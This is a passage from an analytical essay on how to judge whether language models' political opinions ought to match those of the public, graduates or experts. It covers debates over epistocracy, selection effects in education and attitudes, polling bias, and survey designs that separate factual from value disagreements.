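The effect has the same direction in all three versions, but the largest effect is two and a half times the smallest. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers to leave out authoritarian attitudes because learning about politics early in life may affect whether people develop them. Someone who considers these attitudes part of a person's values would include them. Statistics can't settle that disagreement, so a study of language models would have to report several versions.

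The philosopher David Estlund raised a broader objection in a reply to Caplan that Cato Unbound (2006) published. Political decisions are usually moral decisions as well, and some unmeasured trait that goes with higher education might narrow educated people's moral outlook. Estlund granted that Caplan had controlled for race, class, gender and religion, but pointed out that we only know to check these because of past mistakes. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, generalise the worry: choosing voters by their observed competence will often produce a biased group, whatever the measure of competence. (Epistocracy is rule by the knowledgeable.)

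Ahlstrom-Vij answers that the mere possibility of an unknown bias can't be decisive, because every existing electoral system might have one. This is a fair reply about whether a system of government is legitimate, but it is weaker when applied to measuring language models. The differences between graduates and the informed public may be a few points, and a bias of that size would be enough to ruin the result.

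Another objection is that informed people are just better at following their own side's politicians. John Zaller found that people who score well on political quizzes more consistently accept messages that fit their ideology and reject those that don't. Ahlstrom-Vij interprets this as a sensible division of labour, in which people rely on specialists who share their values. Even on that interpretation, an informed public is more divided by party than the real one, and its average opinion can be one that few of its members hold. Researchers should therefore compare a model with informed Democrats and informed Republicans separately.

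The polls used in these comparisons aren't neutral either. According to *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality*, an earlier article by Althaus, poorly informed people choose "no opinion" more often and answer more randomly when they do give an opinion. Informed people, who tend to be better off, therefore influence poll results disproportionately, and this can exaggerate support for conservative economic policy. A model could match a published poll on taxes partly because the poll leans towards the opinions of the affluent.

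### When experts define knowledge

Using experts as the standard of knowledge introduces the experts' interests and values. Nordhaus and Rivers scored their American respondents' economic knowledge by counting answers as correct if they agreed with the Chicago panel of economists. This is harmless for a question such as what happens to bond prices when interest rates rise. But deciding whether the gains from free trade "far outweigh" the effects on jobs involves a judgment about how much the jobs matter. An estimate of what an informed public would think, if based on such a score, would move the public towards economists partly by definition.

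Nordhaus and Rivers's results also give reason to doubt that education produces agreement with economists. They identified the five strongest predictors of people's answers to each of 15 economic and scientific questions. Of these 75 predictors, 25 concerned ideology or politics, 11 religion and 13 knowledge or education, and level of education seldom appeared. A predictor can be strong without being a cause, and ideology may affect which facts people learn. Earlier studies reached different conclusions. Nordhaus and Rivers cite one by Walstad and Rebeck, in which economic knowledge was the only significant predictor of agreement with economists on all six policy questions, and one by Blinder and Krueger, in which ideology influenced policy opinions more than knowledge or self-interest did.

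One way around these difficulties is to inform people and then ask what they think. Deliberative polls do this by giving a representative group good information and several days to discuss it. Althaus objects that being informed also involves habits of thought that take much longer to develop. Camara and colleagues propose having people bet on the outcome of a vote before taking part in it, with large rewards for accurate predictions. Anyone who suspects that their own interests resemble other people's would then have a reason to find out what those interests are. So far this is a mathematical result that hasn't been tested in an experiment, and it assumes that people can learn what a policy is worth to them with finite effort. On a question about tradition, there may be no such value to learn.

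### Whether education changes attitudes

If university changed people's opinions by teaching them things, a language model's match with graduates' opinions would be some evidence that it reflects knowledge. But graduates' opinions may already have differed from other people's before university. Lancee and Sarrasin (2015) tested this in *Educated Preferences or Selection Effects?*, using attitudes towards immigrants. The gap between education groups in these attitudes is one of the most consistent findings in survey research.

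The study used a Swiss survey that interviewed the same people every year from 1999 to 2011. The sample was 4,339 Swiss-born citizens aged 13 to 30, who gave 16,571 yearly answers in total. The question was whether Switzerland should offer foreigners the same opportunities as Swiss citizens or give citizens better ones. In 28% of the answers, people preferred better opportunities for citizens.

Most earlier studies compared people with different levels of education at one point in time. Lancee and Sarrasin instead compared each person's attitudes in different years. Someone who supports equal opportunities at 16 and still does after finishing university at 25 adds to the gap between graduates and non-graduates in an ordinary survey, but shows no effect of education when compared with themselves at 16.

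With this method, almost all the association between education and attitudes disappeared. People differed greatly from one another but changed little as they went through education. More educated people even became more likely to oppose equal opportunities when they started work, which would be odd if education had made them permanently more tolerant. Lancee and Sarrasin conclude that the gap comes mostly from who goes into higher education. Children of educated parents are more likely to go to university, and parents pass on political attitudes.

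The study is stronger evidence about the teenage years than about university. Only 7% of the yearly answers came from people who had finished a university degree. The survey also recorded the highest level a person had completed, so a student's first years at university count as time before the degree, and the comparison will miss part of any change in attitudes early in a course. It also can't detect effects of schooling before age 13. A Belgian study that interviewed people at 16, 18 and 21 found that those in higher tracks started with more positive attitudes and that the gap then widened, which is consistent with both explanations.

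The Swiss result weakens the argument that language models match graduates' opinions because they have picked up what people learn at university. If graduates were already more favourable to immigrants as teenagers, a model that shares their attitude may instead have picked up the attitudes of the families that send their children to university. This applies to one question about equal treatment, which is mostly a matter of values, and education could still change beliefs about trade or vaccines. The finding that educated Americans think more like economists comes from comparing different people at one time, so it can't rule out selection.

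### Whether models ought to match the public

A gap between a model and the public is a fault only if the model ought to match the public, and on questions of fact there is a good case that it shouldn't. Caplan's essay cites a survey in which 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest items in the federal budget, and only 14% named Social Security, which is one of the largest. A chatbot that gave the popular answer would reflect public opinion but be wrong about the budget. Caplan adds that voters' errors don't cancel out, because people tend to make the same ones, and that everybody has to live with the resulting policies. If Dan Williams is right that chatbots move opinion towards experts, the effect would do most good on questions like these.

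Ahlstrom-Vij's argument goes further, implying that following informed opinion can be a way of respecting the public. Someone might vote to reduce immigration because they believe it will help the economy, then regret the vote when they learn that it won't. On this view, the person never really preferred the policy, and a government that acts on informed preferences gives people what they want. By the same reasoning, a model could arguably represent people better by giving the answers they would give if they were informed than by repeating their current opinions.

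Many people would not accept that claim. An observer who tells voters what they really prefer may be wrong, and the estimates above depend on which traits researchers hold constant. Ahlstrom-Vij's proposal also keeps the vote, since every citizen is interviewed and the calculation starts from their answers, whereas a chatbot company consults nobody before its model takes a position.

Expertise gives a model little authority on questions of values. Grundmann argues in *We can't trust experts, but we can't live without them* that scientists' facts don't imply particular actions, and that specialists are of little help once values conflict. Knowing more about the history of Sunday closing doesn't make someone a better judge of whether to keep it. If a model's answers match graduates' views on such a question, everyone who asks gets one group's values.

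This doesn't mean the model should side with the majority. In the Sunday closing example, a model that always answered yes would ignore 47.5% of the public. One that answered yes 52.5% of the time would get a perfect match score, but each user would receive only one side's view, chosen more or less at random. Explaining how and why opinion divides would serve users better than either approach, though a multiple-choice survey couldn't score that answer. It is also unclear which public the model should match, since the same model answers people in Sweden and Bulgaria, and opinion on immigration can change considerably within a few years.

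Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, support a limited role for language models on different grounds. They reviewed projects that use models to summarise public consultations, find points of agreement or predict how individuals would vote. They argue that fair and transparent procedures have to settle deep disagreements about values, and that a model's prediction of what people want can't replace those procedures. They are more hopeful about models that help people find information and hold leaders to account. They discuss formal decision-making rather than a chatbot's default stance, but a model that informs people without deciding for them would fit their argument better than one that matches any group's opinions, including the majority's.

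### Questions that mix facts and values

Most political questions involve both facts and values. In the 1996 survey of economists and the public, 47% of the public called "too many immigrants" a major reason why the economy was not doing better, while 80% of economists said it was no reason at all. That is a disagreement about economic effects, on which economists have evidence. Caplan argues that a policy based on the facts would mean debating how much to increase immigration, but this assumes that economic gains should decide the matter. A voter could accept everything economists say about wages and taxes and still want fewer immigrants, for the sake of a settled community or a common language.

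Ahlstrom-Vij's regretful voter cared only about the economy, so correcting one belief was enough to reverse the vote. Surveys seldom record whether a respondent's opinion depends on a single belief in this way or also on other concerns. Similarly, when a model answers "no" to a question about whether to reduce immigration, its answer may match economists' views about the effects of immigration, graduates' views about what matters, or both.

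Researchers could separate differences in knowledge from differences in values by stating the facts in the question. They might ask graduates, non-graduates and models whether a country should admit 100,000 more immigrants a year if this would raise average incomes by 1% and leave low-paid workers' wages unchanged, then ask again with those wages falling by 2%. If graduates and non-graduates disagree about immigration in general but agree when the effects are stated, their disagreement was mostly about facts. If they still disagree, the disagreement is mostly about values, and a model whose answers remain closer to the graduates' reflects their values.

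Stating the effects in the question only works if people believe them. Many won't, as shown by the Americans who rejected a petrol tax because they didn't trust the government to cut other taxes in return. Someone who thinks the 1% figure is propaganda will answer a different question from the one asked. A model will usually accept the premise, which could make it look more responsive to facts than people are. Asking respondents afterwards whether they believed the figures would show how many did not.
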